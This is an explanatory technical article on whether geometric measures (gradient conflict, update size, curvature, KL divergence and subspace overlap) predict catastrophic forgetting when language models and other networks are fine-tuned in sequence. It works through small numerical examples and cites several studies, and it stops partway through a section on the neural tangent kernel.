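# Do gradient conflict, update size and subspace overlap predict forgetting in sequential training?

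## Forgetting in sequential training and the measures proposed to predict it

Sequential training means training one neural network on a series of tasks or datasets, with each stage starting from the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) that the last stage produced. Developers routinely adapt language models this way. They train a large model once on general text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. The later training often damages earlier abilities, which is called forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Researchers have proposed several geometric quantities that might predict forgetting and take little compute, most of them calculated from the network's weights and gradients.

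Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) give a typical case in *Towards Continual Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about eight billion weights, on worked solutions to science questions. Its accuracy on science rose from 60.2% to 77.6%. Its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, fell from 91.5% to 36.6%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 85.6% to 46.2%. But its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell only from 94.8% to 93.9%. This pattern would be hard to guess from the subject of the training data. The severity of forgetting also varies with the data. The model's average score on five general benchmarks fell by 25.5 points after training on the science data and by 57.3 points after training on a set of financial questions. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*,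 Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) examined almost 30 commonly used combinations of model and training recipe. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, far less than the research literature had led them to expect.

The problem was known before language models existed. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, and Ratcliff did so soon afterwards. French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits those two papers with bringing it to the field's attention. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one until it answered them all, then on 17 sums involving two. After a single round of practice on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones properly. It even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which appeared in both sets. McCloskey and Cohen also concluded that more new learning causes more disruption, an early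 form of the idea that the size of a weight change should predict forgetting.

### What counts as forgetting

The survey *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Learning* (Aleixo, Colonna and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus on how to assess forgetting. Three definitions are common.

The first is a rise in loss. For a language model, the loss on a text is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). Forgetting is the old task's loss after the new training minus its loss before, so a positive number means the model got worse at the old task. In a small demonstration, Chavan and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights for 60 steps on eight short facts, such as the capital of France. Its loss on four unrelated sentences started at about 2.81 and rose by 13.0.

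A drop in score, such as HumanEval's 54.9 points in the case above, is easier to interpret. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, report "backward transfer", which is final accuracy minus the accuracy right after learning a task, averaged over all tasks but the last, so forgetting makes it negative. On rotated handwritten digits, an ordinary network's backward transfer was −0.08 after one pass through each task's data and −0.40 after five.

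Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure the drop from the best earlier score instead. In their example, accuracy on a first task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 as the network learns three more tasks. The drop is 0.3 from the best score but only 0.2 from the initial score, because learning the second task improved accuracy on the first before later tasks reduced it. However, the best of several noisy scores tends to be above the true level, so a model whose ability never changed will still show a little forgetting by this measure.

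Loss and benchmark score can also change by very different amounts. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on it rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but a model that picks the most likely answer is still right. On a yes-or-no question, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 adds only 0.04 to the loss but makes the model's answer wrong. Geometric measures concern the loss or the output probabilities, so checking them against benchmark scores adds a source of error.

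An average score can also hide forgetting. If ten questions in a hundred go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, the score does not change. Harmon and colleagues therefore count right-to-wrong changes question by question and subtract the number expected from guessing alone. This correction is needed because a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions, both before and after training, will go from right to wrong on about a quarter of them.

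### The geometric measures

Most of the measures can be worked out by hand for a network with two weights, x and y. Suppose the old task's loss is L = ½(10x² + y²) and the weights are x = 0.3 and y = 4. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one per weight, which here is (10x, y) = (3, 4). It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and plain gradient descent moves the weights a small step the opposite way.

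Gradient cosine compares two tasks' gradients, a and b, at the same weights:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a·b multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Let the new task's gradient be (0, −2). The product with (3, 4) is −8, the lengths are 5 and 2, and the cosine is −0.8. A negative value is gradient conflict. A step of 0.1 times the new gradient, taken downhill for the new task, moves y from 4 to 4.2 and raises the old loss from 8.45 to 9.27.

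Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used the sign of that product to test for interference. Their method, gradient episodic memory, stores some examples of each old task and, at every step, computes the product of the new task's gradient with each old task's gradient. A step is unlikely to raise an old loss if no product is negative, so the method alters the step only when at least one is. They assume that the loss is nearly linear over one small step and that the stored examples represent the old tasks. Later studies often compute the cosine separately for each layer. For instance, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry Conflict*, report the mean cosine and the fraction of pairs whose cosine is negative.

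An update is the weights after training minus the weights before, and the update norm is its length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. If training moves the weights from (0.3, 4) to (0.6, 4.4), the update is (0.3, 0.4) and its norm is 0.5. In a chain of tasks, researchers have to state whether they measure the update from the previous stage or from the original pretrained model, since the two measurements can differ greatly.

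Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) complicates the measurement of update size. It keeps each layer's weight matrix W fixed and learns an addition BA, the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A. If B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 4), BA has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). The second row is a multiple of the first, so BA has rank 1. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 addition has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Doubling B and halving A doesn't change BA or the model, so a meaningful update norm must be computed from BA rather than from B and A separately.

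Curvature is how sharply the loss bends along a direction, and it is given by the Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In the two-weight example, H has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An update Δ from the minimum of the old task's loss, at (0, 0), raises that loss by ½ΔᵀHΔ. Moving 0.2 along x therefore raises the old task's loss by 0.20, while moving the same distance along y raises it by only 0.02.

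KL divergence compares models' outputs rather than their weights. For two probability distributions p and q, it is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible outcomes. If a model's probabilities for two words change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 when p is the old distribution and 0.37 when p is the new one, so the direction needs stating. Chavan and colleagues use the original model's distribution as p.

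The Fisher matrix F connects the two views. It is the average, over examples, of the gradient of log p multiplied by its own transpose. Chaudhry and colleagues use the standard result that the KL divergence for a small update Δ is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. Suppose a model with weights u and v answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = 2u + v. When both weights are zero, this probability is one half and F has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.25). Changing u by 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.005. Changing u by 0.1 and v by −0.2 is a larger update, but z stays at zero, so the output does not change.

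Real networks have too many weights to store the full matrix, so Chaudhry and colleagues, like others, keep only its diagonal. In this example, the divergence calculated from the diagonal alone would be 0.01 for the second, harmless move, twice the figure for the move that does change the output.

The remaining measures compare subspaces, such as planes through the origin. Each subspace is spanned by the main directions of a task's gradients, its update, or its features (the activity that its inputs produce inside a layer). Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning one subspace, and the columns of V do the same for the other, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of UᵀV. For example, if one plane in three-dimensional space contains the first two axes, and another contains the first axis and the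 direction (0, 0.5, 0.87), they share the first axis, so one principal angle is 0 degrees. The other is 60 degrees, the angle between the second axis and (0, 0.5, 0.87).

A common summary of subspace overlap is the average squared cosine, here (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. An overlap figure means little without its chance level, because two randomly oriented planes in three dimensions overlap by 0.667 on average, while two random sets of 16 directions among 4,096 overlap by only 0.004. Wang and colleagues instead use the subspace alignment ratio. They project one task's update onto the other task's main directions, divide the projected length by the update's full length, and average the result over both orders. An update (3, 4) projected onto the first axis keeps 3 of its length of 5, for a one-way ratio of 0.6, or 0.36 if squared.

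French argued in the early 1990s that interference came from overlapping patterns of activity in a network's hidden layer. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks: Can It Be Predicted, Can It Be Prevented?*, a workshop report from that period, describes a technique of French's that separated these patterns and significantly reduced forgetting.

### What can be known before training

A developer could use a good predictor to avoid a harmful dataset before paying to train on it, or to choose among datasets and training orders. A predictor could also replace testing every old ability after each run, which is expensive. Harmon and colleagues used 12 benchmarks with close to 100 subdomains to map what their models had lost. A measure that is only available after training ends could still replace testing, but most of the measures above are available too late to serve as a warning.

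| Measure | Earliest moment | Old-task material needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | Before training | Old examples with answers, or their gradient saved at the same weights |
| Overlap of gradient or feature subspaces | Before training | Old examples, or main directions saved from them |
| Curvature or Fisher matrix alone | Before training | Old examples, or a saved matrix |
| Update size weighted by curvature or Fisher matrix | After training | Old examples, or a saved matrix |
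| Update norm | After training | None |
| Overlap between two tasks' updates | After training | The old task's update, but no examples |
| KL divergence | After training | Old inputs without answers, and the old model or its saved outputs |

Advance measures can be computed before training on the new task, while after-the-fact measures need the weights that this training produces. All the advance measures in the table draw on old data at some point. This is a serious obstacle for a language model, because "the old task" is everything the model learned from its pretraining text. Chavan and colleagues consider it infeasible to reconstruct a representative sample of such text and instead measure KL divergence on WikiText-2, a general collection. By contrast, *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) relates forgetting to the gradient similarity of individual questions, which requires having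 those questions.

Many papers blur this distinction by using "predict" for a correlation between two quantities that exist only once training is over. Wang and colleagues, for example, include update norm in their ranking of "predictors" of forgetting. A developer who has the finished weights could simply test the model. Such a correlation may therefore help to explain forgetting, or save some testing, but it gives no advance warning.

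Three statistics recur in these studies. Pearson correlation, from −1 to 1, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation replaces the values with their ranks, so it measures only whether the quantities rise together in order. R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a fitted model accounts for. Suppose four runs have update norms of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and lose 1, 2, 3 and 40 points. The rank correlation is 1, the Pearson correlation is 0.80, and a straight line has an R-squared of 0.64. Ranks are enough to choose the safest run, but not to predict how many points the fourth will lose.

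All three measures can describe runs that the researcher has already seen, but a formula with enough adjustable parameters will fit those runs whether or not it reflects a real relationship. Forecasting is a harder test because the researcher must fix the formula before applying it to runs that weren't used to build it. On such runs, R-squared can fall below zero, which means the formula does worse than guessing the average every time.

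*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a proper forecast. It described each candidate fine-tuning run by 14 features of its dataset and 10 features of a 100-step trial, including the norm of the weight change so far. It chose the features without using the test runs, then forecast the final scores of 370 held-out runs on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The typical error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of forecasts fell within three points. In an illustrative batch of ten runs, skipping the predicted failures cut computing time from about 30 GPU-hours to 18.7. *TuneAhead* forecast final scores rather than forgetting, but all these runs started from the same model, so the change in score differs from the final score only by a constant. The weight-change norm was only one of 24 features, so the accuracy of the whole forecast is not evidence that geometry was responsible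 for it.

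## What the loss expansion says each measure can and cannot predict

The loss expansion is a formula for how the old task's loss changes when new training moves the network's weights. Most of the geometric measures correspond to one part of this formula, so it shows when each could predict forgetting and when it could not.

### The gradient term and the curvature term

Let w be the weights after training on the old task, L the old task's loss, and d the update from the new training. Picture a straight line from w to w + d, with s as the fraction of the way along it. The loss on this line is a function of one number, f(s) = L(w + sd). Its slope at the start is g·d, where g is the old task's gradient at w, and its second derivative there is dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian. A Taylor expansion, which estimates a function from its derivatives at one point, then gives

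L(w + d) − L(w) ≈ g·d + ½dᵀHd

The gradient term, g·d, can raise or lower the loss, and it doubles if the update doubles in length. The curvature term, ½dᵀHd, quadruples.

The formula is approximate because curvature usually changes along the line. A weighted average of the curvature makes it exact for any smooth loss:

L(w + d) − L(w) = g·d + ½dᵀH̄d, with H̄ = 2∫₀¹(1 − s) H(w + sd) ds

Curvature near the start of the line gets more weight in H̄ than curvature near the end. Suppose a network has one weight, x, and its old loss is 50x² + 5,000x⁴. Moving x from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 1.0. The curvature is 100 at the start and 700 at the end. Using the starting value gives a predicted rise of 0.5, and using the final value gives 3.5. The weighted average, H̄, is 200, which gives the correct 1.0. But H̄ depends on where training ends, so the exact formula can only explain forgetting after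 it has happened. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) uses it this way for reinforcement learning.

### A worked example

Let the old loss be L = (100x² + y²)/2. Its gradient is (100x, y). Its curvature is 100 along x and 1 along y everywhere, so the two-term formula is exact. The optimum is (0, 0).

| Starting weights | Move | Gradient term | Curvature term | Change in old loss |
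|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1 along x | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0.9 along y | 0 | 0.405 | +0.405 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 along x | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| (0.01, 0) | −0.1 along x | −0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |

From the optimum, the move along y is nine times as long as the move along x but causes less forgetting, so ranking the two moves by update norm gives the wrong order of forgetting.

At (0, 1) the old task's gradient is (0, 1). If a new task's gradient lies along x, its cosine with the old gradient is zero, but a step of 0.1 along x still doubles the old loss, from 0.5 to 1.0.

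At (0.01, 0) the old gradient is (1, 0). If the new task's gradient points the same way, the cosine is 1, the best possible value. A downhill step of 0.1 then takes x from 0.01 to −0.09, past the old optimum, and raises the old loss from 0.005 to 0.405. The gradient term alone predicts that the loss will fall by 0.1, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.005 and cannot go below zero.

A positive cosine therefore rules out forgetting only for short steps. Let t be the length of a step straight down the new task's gradient, c the gradient cosine, and κ the old loss's curvature in that direction. The old loss changes by −t‖g‖c + ½κt². When c and κ are positive, the step lowers the old loss only if t is less than 2‖g‖c/κ, which is 0.02 at (0.01, 0). This limit shrinks in proportion to the old gradient's norm, ‖g‖, and reaches zero at the old optimum.

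### Which part each measure captures

Gradient cosine gives the sign of the gradient term for a plain gradient step. It leaves out the lengths of both gradients, the size of the step and all curvature. It also assumes that the update follows the new task's gradient, and common training methods break that assumption. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the weights regardless of the data, an effect that the cosine between the two tasks' loss gradients does not reflect. In a simplified model, *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) shows that weight decay can make features fade even when the new task never activates them and so gives them no gradient.

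The curvature term depends on the update's length and direction, but the update norm measures only its length. Curvature measured before training shows which updates would raise the loss on earlier tasks, but not which update training will produce.

If the chosen subspace contains the old loss's sharpest directions, subspace overlap measures what share of the update lies in them, but not how long the update is. In the worked example, moves of 0.1 and 0.001 along x both lie entirely in the sharp direction, but the first increases the old loss 10,000 times as much. Overlap between two tasks' gradients, features or updates is a weaker guide, because using it also requires assuming that those directions are the ones in which the old loss is sharp. Kernel-based predictors, which compare how two tasks' examples affect a network's outputs, make similar comparisons but include more of the quantities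 that overlap omits.

An update weighted by the Hessian captures the whole curvature term and omits only the gradient term and any change in curvature. Researchers often substitute the Fisher matrix, which takes less computation to estimate. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) distinguishes the Taylor term, which requires the true Hessian, from the surrogate for the damage that a Fisher matrix or another substitute gives.

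For small updates, KL divergence is about ½dᵀFd. This has no gradient term, so it is positive whether later training made the model better or worse at the old task.

### When the old task's gradient is close to zero

Training on the old task drives its gradient towards zero. At an exact minimum, the gradient term is zero and the cosine is undefined, because its formula divides by the gradient's length. Near a minimum, the cosine is defined, but the old gradient is so short that a small measurement error can reverse the cosine's sign. At (0.001, 0) in the worked example, the old gradient is (0.1, 0), and its cosine with a new gradient of (1, 0) is 1. If estimating the old gradient from a sample of data adds an error of (−0.3, 0.2), the measured cosine is −0.71. Even the correct cosine would be of little use here, because for a downhill step of 0.1 the curvature term of 0.5 far outweighs the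 gradient term of −0.01.

Errors of this relative size are realistic. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) compared gradients from small batches with the gradient over the full training set, for a network learning handwritten digits, and concluded that the noise was considerably larger than the gradient itself. Larger samples reduce the noise but can't make a tiny gradient term important.

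In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, Ibrahim (2026) used gradient descent to train simulated electrical circuits on two tasks in sequence. The first task was to output 1 for one input and 0 for another, and the second ranged from the same targets to the reverse. The cosine between the tasks' gradients was reliable at both extremes but varied more in between, partly because one task's gradient can be very small near a compromise. Across a wider set of randomly chosen second tasks, the initial cosine had a correlation of −0.691 with the rise in the first task's loss. A plain comparison of the two tasks' targets did better, with a correlation of 0.945. These circuits were a favourable case for the cosine because the first task's gradient had not vanished, as shown by the slight improvement on that task when training continued on an identical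 second one.

Measuring the cosine just after the new training starts creates a different problem, because almost any new task will conflict with a fully learned old task after one step. Suppose the old task is at a minimum and the new task has gradient b. A small step −ηb changes the old gradient from zero to about −ηHb. Its dot product with b is −ηbᵀHb, which is negative whenever the old loss curves upwards along b. In the worked example, a first step along x and a first step along y both lead to a cosine of −1, even though the old loss has 100 times as much curvature along x.

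*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that the curvature term often dominates once a base model is close to a local optimum for the abilities it should retain. But as Ding and colleagues point out, a small gradient alone doesn't establish that the curvature term is larger. That also depends on how far the weights move and on the curvature in that direction. At (0, 0.1), for example, the old gradient has a length of only 0.1, yet moving another 0.1 along y adds 0.01 through the gradient term and 0.005 through the curvature term.

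Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured the gradient and curvature terms in small image classifiers with at most about 270,000 weights. Forgetting was the rise in the old task's test loss. In three setups the network had learned the old task well, with average accuracy of at least 97%, and the old gradient was 2–7% as long as the new one. After 20 steps on the new task, the gradient term made up 25–35% of the combined size of the two terms when each task had its own outputs and forgetting was slow, and 10–12% when the tasks shared outputs and forgetting was fast. However, the gradient term poorly predicted which runs would forget most. In the slow case, its rank correlations with final forgetting were 0.01, −0.29 and 0.04, compared with 0.84, 0.71 and 0.87 for the curvature term.

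A fourth network gave the opposite result. It reached only 78% accuracy on its tasks, and its old gradient was 94% as long as the new one in the slow case. The gradient term then made up 57% of the total and had a rank correlation of 0.43 with forgetting, compared with 0.17 for curvature. Language models learn some abilities far better than others, so a small gradient on general text doesn't guarantee a small gradient on, say, programming problems.

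### Why the curvature bound is not a prediction

If the old task is at a minimum and its curvature stays constant, the largest curvature in any direction sets a limit on forgetting. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derive the limit by dropping the gradient term and replacing the curvature along the update with λ, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue:

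L(w + d) − L(w) ≈ ½dᵀHd ≤ ½λ‖d‖²

In the worked example, λ is 100. For a move of 0.1 along x, the bound is 0.5, which equals the true damage. For a move of 0.9 along y, the bound is 40.5, but the true damage is 0.405. The bound is 81 times as high for the second move, although that move does less damage. A low bound rules out severe forgetting if the approximation holds, but a high bound is consistent with almost any amount of forgetting.

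Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is likely to be loose in networks with many weights, because an update would rarely point along the single sharpest direction by chance. But they found a high correlation between the bound and forgetting on two variants of a handwritten-digit dataset, across runs with different learning rates, batch sizes and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). These runs differ greatly in both curvature and update size, so even a loose bound can rank them well. The correlation is weaker evidence that the bound can compare two fine-tuning datasets applied to the same model, because λ is then identical and the bound ranks the datasets only by update norm.

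The bound also depends on the quadratic approximation. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) calls the bound vacuous when the weights can move an arbitrary distance, but it also reports a clear correlation between sharpness and forgetting in networks whose weights moved too far for the approximation to hold. Sharpness may therefore be a useful indicator where the derivation no longer applies, but the correlation there isn't evidence for the derivation.

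Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, replace the worst case with a quantity they measure. They write the curvature term as

½ × α × ‖d‖² × average curvature

where α is the curvature along the update divided by the average over all directions. A random update has an α of about 1. In the worked example the average curvature is 50.5, so α is 1.98 for a move along x and 0.02 for a move along y.

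With only two weights, α can't exceed 2. In deep networks, Peng and colleagues found values around 1,000. Nearly 10% of the update's squared length lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions, and alignment was strong even when the old task was image classification and the new one was sentence sentiment classification. Random moves of the same size caused negligible forgetting. Over the first 80 steps, the gradient term explained little of the rise in old loss or had the wrong sign, while the curvature term matched the early rise well. These measurements are strong evidence against treating the update as a random vector relative to the old task's sharp directions, as Mirzadeh and colleagues had suggested, and against using update norm without direction.

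Peng and colleagues trace the alignment to the weight matrices learned on the old task. These matrices pass signals strongly in only a few directions, and both the old task's curvature and the new task's gradient depend on them. The proof covers only the first step of training in linear networks.

### How well the approximation holds in language models

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (*A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, 2026) tested the approximation while training a language model with 150 million weights on three billion tokens. At ten points in the run, they replaced the true loss with a quadratic one built from the gradient and curvature at that point. They then continued training on the quadratic loss and measured how long it predicted the true fall in loss to within 10%. In runs with a batch size of 64, the quadratic loss failed almost immediately when it was built halfway through training.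 It lasted for 5.2% of the full training budget when it was built 80% of the way through, and for 9.4% when it was built at the end, close to the 10% maximum they tested.

This is encouraging for fine-tuning, which normally starts after pretraining. But the model kept training on the same kind of text, so the experiment didn't test a change of task. The learning rate also fell during these runs, so the weights probably moved less in the later stretches.

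Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned language models with 60 million weights on computer code, then compared the actual loss on pretraining text with the prediction from ½dᵀHd, using the real update from each run. The prediction was close at low fine-tuning learning rates but increasingly overestimated the loss at higher ones. According to the exact formula, an overestimate means that the average curvature along the path was lower than at the start, or that the omitted gradient term was negative.

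The prediction also became less accurate for models with more pretraining. This seems to conflict with the results of Meterez and colleagues, but the experiments varied different things. Meterez and colleagues compared early and late points within one run that used about 20 tokens per weight, while Watts and colleagues compared finished models trained on up to 3,200 tokens per weight. Widely used models are often closer to the second case. For example, OLMo-2-1B, an open model in that study, was trained on four trillion tokens, or thousands per weight.

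Watts and colleagues also changed the curvature deliberately by pretraining some models with sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks weights whose loss stays low under small disturbances. At the same loss on the code data, the pretraining loss of these models rose by about 0.1 instead of 0.5. Their curvature along the fine-tuning update was also lower, as the formula would suggest. This is better evidence that curvature contributes to forgetting than a correlation across unrelated runs would be. But this curvature can't be used to predict forgetting before fine-tuning, because it was measured along the update that fine-tuning produced.

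Results for larger models are less complete. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports that, on two simple tasks, treating the outputs of models with 7 to 34 billion weights as linear functions of small weight changes gives negligible error. Even if the outputs were perfectly linear in the weights, the loss would still have a curvature term, because it is a curved function of the outputs.

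A poor estimate of curvature can also cause more error than the approximation itself. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a second-order prediction based on the Fisher matrix differed from the measured change in loss by a factor of 196 to 383. One likely cause was that the code averaged the gradient over 1,024 tokens before squaring it, which cancels most of the variation between tokens. If the gradients of individual tokens are independent and average to zero, this makes the estimate about 1,024 times too small. The model was also not at a minimum, so the Fisher matrix did not have to match the Hessian.

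### Why measurements at the start of training go out of date

The gradient and curvature at w describe the old loss near w, but training moves away from w. In the worked example, suppose training on the new task keeps decreasing x from 0.01 to −0.09. The gradient cosine starts at 1 and becomes −1 as soon as x passes zero, a tenth of the way along, even though the curvature stays the same.

Recalculating the gradient at every step would solve this problem. If the steps are very small, adding up g·d over all of them gives the exact change in the old loss. Gradient conflict can therefore account for all forgetting if researchers keep the gradients' lengths and measure throughout training. This is why gradient episodic memory checks its stored examples at every step. But measuring this way requires old data throughout the new training, and the total is available only at the end.

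Even a weak interaction can matter if it persists. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) use the product of two gradients to estimate how learning one token changes a language model's confidence in another. They distinguish sudden damage, caused by a few strongly conflicting updates, from slow erosion, in which many small effects add up in the same direction. They also find that training changes the connections that carry these effects, so an estimate made at one point in training may not hold later.

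Curvature can change just as much. Ding and colleagues found that an old task's curvature along one fixed direction went from positive to negative during later training.

Kwapong tested how long a saved description of the old task remains useful. After training on the old task, Kwapong stored its gradient and its 20 sharpest directions, with their curvatures, and then discarded the data. The main predictor, the Lie bracket, combined this summary with the new task's gradient and curvature during the first 20 of roughly 400 steps. It is H_B g_A − H_A g_B, where g is the gradient, H is the Hessian, A is the old task and B is the new one. To leading order, it describes how much the final weights differ between taking a step on A and then B, and taking a step on B and then A. Most of its predictive power came from H_A g_B, which indicates how quickly the old task's gradient changes as the weights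 move along the new task's gradient.

When forgetting was slow and the network had learned the old task well, the stored bracket had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.81 with final forgetting, compared with 0.33 to 0.58 for update size weighted by a diagonal Fisher matrix. On one dataset, the bracket also predicted forgetting much better than retesting the old task after the same few steps (0.70 against 0.33), probably because too little forgetting had happened by then for a test to detect.

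When forgetting was fast, the weights soon left the region the summary described. The stored bracket's correlation was 0.40 on handwritten digits and 0.46 on photographs. Recalculating the bracket from old data at the current weights raised these to 0.69 and 0.81, but did not improve the correlation on a third dataset. Storing 50 or 100 sharp directions for the photographs instead of 20 raised the correlation only to 0.49, so the main problem was distance from the old weights rather than missing detail.

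The summaries also became less predictive over sequences of five tasks. On images of clothing, where forgetting was slow, the stored bracket's lead over the Fisher-weighted measure was 0.48 when the summary was one task old, but only 0.04 across summaries of all ages. Recalculating from the old data gave a similar decline. Kwapong suggests that by then the model was no longer near the old task's minimum, so the old task's gradient had started to matter again, but the evidence for this is indirect.

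## Overlap between tasks in solvable models and controlled experiments

If two tasks rely on the same directions in weight space, training on one should disturb the other. But if the tasks have similar solutions along those directions, a model that has learned the old task has already learned part of the new one, so its weights need to change less. Some models are simple enough that researchers can work out exactly how these effects combine.

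### Two tasks with one input each

A linear model with weights w outputs the dot product w·x for an input x. Suppose tasks A and B have one input each, a and b, which are vectors of length 1 with an angle t between them. Suppose also that one set of weights, w*, gives the right label for both inputs. If e = w − w*, the model's error on any input x is e·x.

The gradient of the squared error on a is a multiple of a, so training on A moves the weights only along a. Training until the error is zero removes the part of the gap along a and leaves the rest. Training on B then moves the weights by −(b·e)b, which changes the output on a by −(b·e) cos t.

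To find b·e, write b as cos t times a plus sin t times n, where n is the unit vector perpendicular to a in the plane of the two inputs. After training on A, the gap has no part along a, so b·e = sin t (n·e₀), where e₀ is the gap at the very start. The error on A was zero before training on B, so the rise in A's squared error is

forgetting = cos²t · sin²t · (n·e₀)² ≤ cos²t · sin²t · ‖e₀‖²

The factor sin t reflects how much of task B the model still has to learn, and cos t reflects how strongly learning it disturbs task A.

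For example, let a be (1, 0), let b lie at 45 degrees to it, and let the rule be (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), training on A moves the weights to (1, 0), which gives the correct output of 1. On b, the output is 0.71 instead of 1.41. Correcting this moves the weights to (1.5, 0.5), so the output on a becomes 1.5 and its squared error is 0.25. The upper limit is 0.5, because ‖e₀‖² is 2. Forgetting is half of that limit because half of the squared gap lay along a.

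The table shows the largest possible values when the initial gap has length 1.

| Angle between inputs | Forgetting | Update norm for task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 60° | 0.1875 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 |

Update norm increases as the angle between the tasks goes from 0 to 90 degrees, so it ranks tasks correctly by forgetting only up to 45 degrees. Training on B starts at an exact minimum of A's quadratic loss, where A's gradient is zero, so gradient cosine is undefined and forgetting equals the curvature term.

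### More inputs, repeated training and long sequences

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version of this result. Each task can have many inputs, as long as some set of weights fits every task and each task leaves some directions in weight space free. The upper limit on forgetting is the largest value of cos²θ · sin²θ over the principal angles θ between the two tasks' input subspaces. The published formula has an extra factor of ½ because it averages the loss over both tasks, and task B's loss is zero.

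Evron and colleagues also prove that forgetting is zero for every possible labelling only if each principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. An average overlap can't show whether this condition holds, because two tasks with angles of 0 and 90 degrees have the same average squared cosine, 0.5, as two tasks with both angles at 45 degrees. The first two tasks have no forgetting, but the second two can reach maximum forgetting.

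If training alternates between tasks A and B, the angle between them that causes the most forgetting shrinks from 45 degrees after one pass through both tasks to 30 degrees after two passes and about 13 degrees after ten. The upper bound on forgetting at the worst angle falls from 0.25 to 0.11 and then to 0.02. Very similar tasks cause little forgetting at first, but each further pass reduces it only slightly.

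A long sequence of tasks can cause much more forgetting than any pair of neighbouring tasks would suggest. Suppose each new task's input lies one degree from the previous one, until the last is at 90 degrees to the first. For a single one-degree step, the two-task limit is only 0.0003. Training on the last task straight after the first would cause no forgetting, but going through all 90 steps can leave a squared error of 0.97 on the first task. Each step barely shortens the remaining gap but turns it slightly, until it points along the first task's input. Evron and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that forgetting can come arbitrarily close to total as the number of tasks grows.

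### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel extends these results to neural networks by treating them as approximately linear in their weights. For an input x, let φ(x) be the output gradient, which lists the slope of the network's output with respect to each weight. A small weight change d changes the output on x by about φ(x)·d. The kernel is the dot product of two inputs' output gradients:

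K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′)

The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much learning x′ affects the output on x. If the loss is half the squared error, one gradient step of size η on x′ changes the output on x by about −η K(x, x′) times the error on x′. For example, if K(x, x′) is 0.5, η is 0.1 and the output on x′ is 2 too low, the step raises the output on x by about 0.1.

If the output gradients barely change during training, the network behaves like the linear model above, with φ(x) in place of x. This is a good approximation for some very wide networks, and it is exact when training changes only a final linear layer. Most networks learn new features as they train, which changes φ.

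Output gradients differ from the loss gradients used in the gradient cosine. For squared error, the loss gradient on an example is the output gradient φ(x) multiplied by the error. The loss gradient becomes zero once the network has learned the example, but φ(x) doesn't, so the kernel can still measure overlap with a fully learned task.

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, derive forgetting under this approximation. They define it as the sum of squared changes in the network's outputs on the old inputs, so even an improvement counts as forgetting. For two tasks, their formula amounts to

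forgetting = ‖Σ O M r‖²

Here r is the new task's remaining error before training, and M converts it into movement along the new task's main directions. O is the overlap matrix, whose singular values are the cosines of the principal angles between the two tasks' output gradients. Σ gives how strongly the old outputs respond to movement in each direction.

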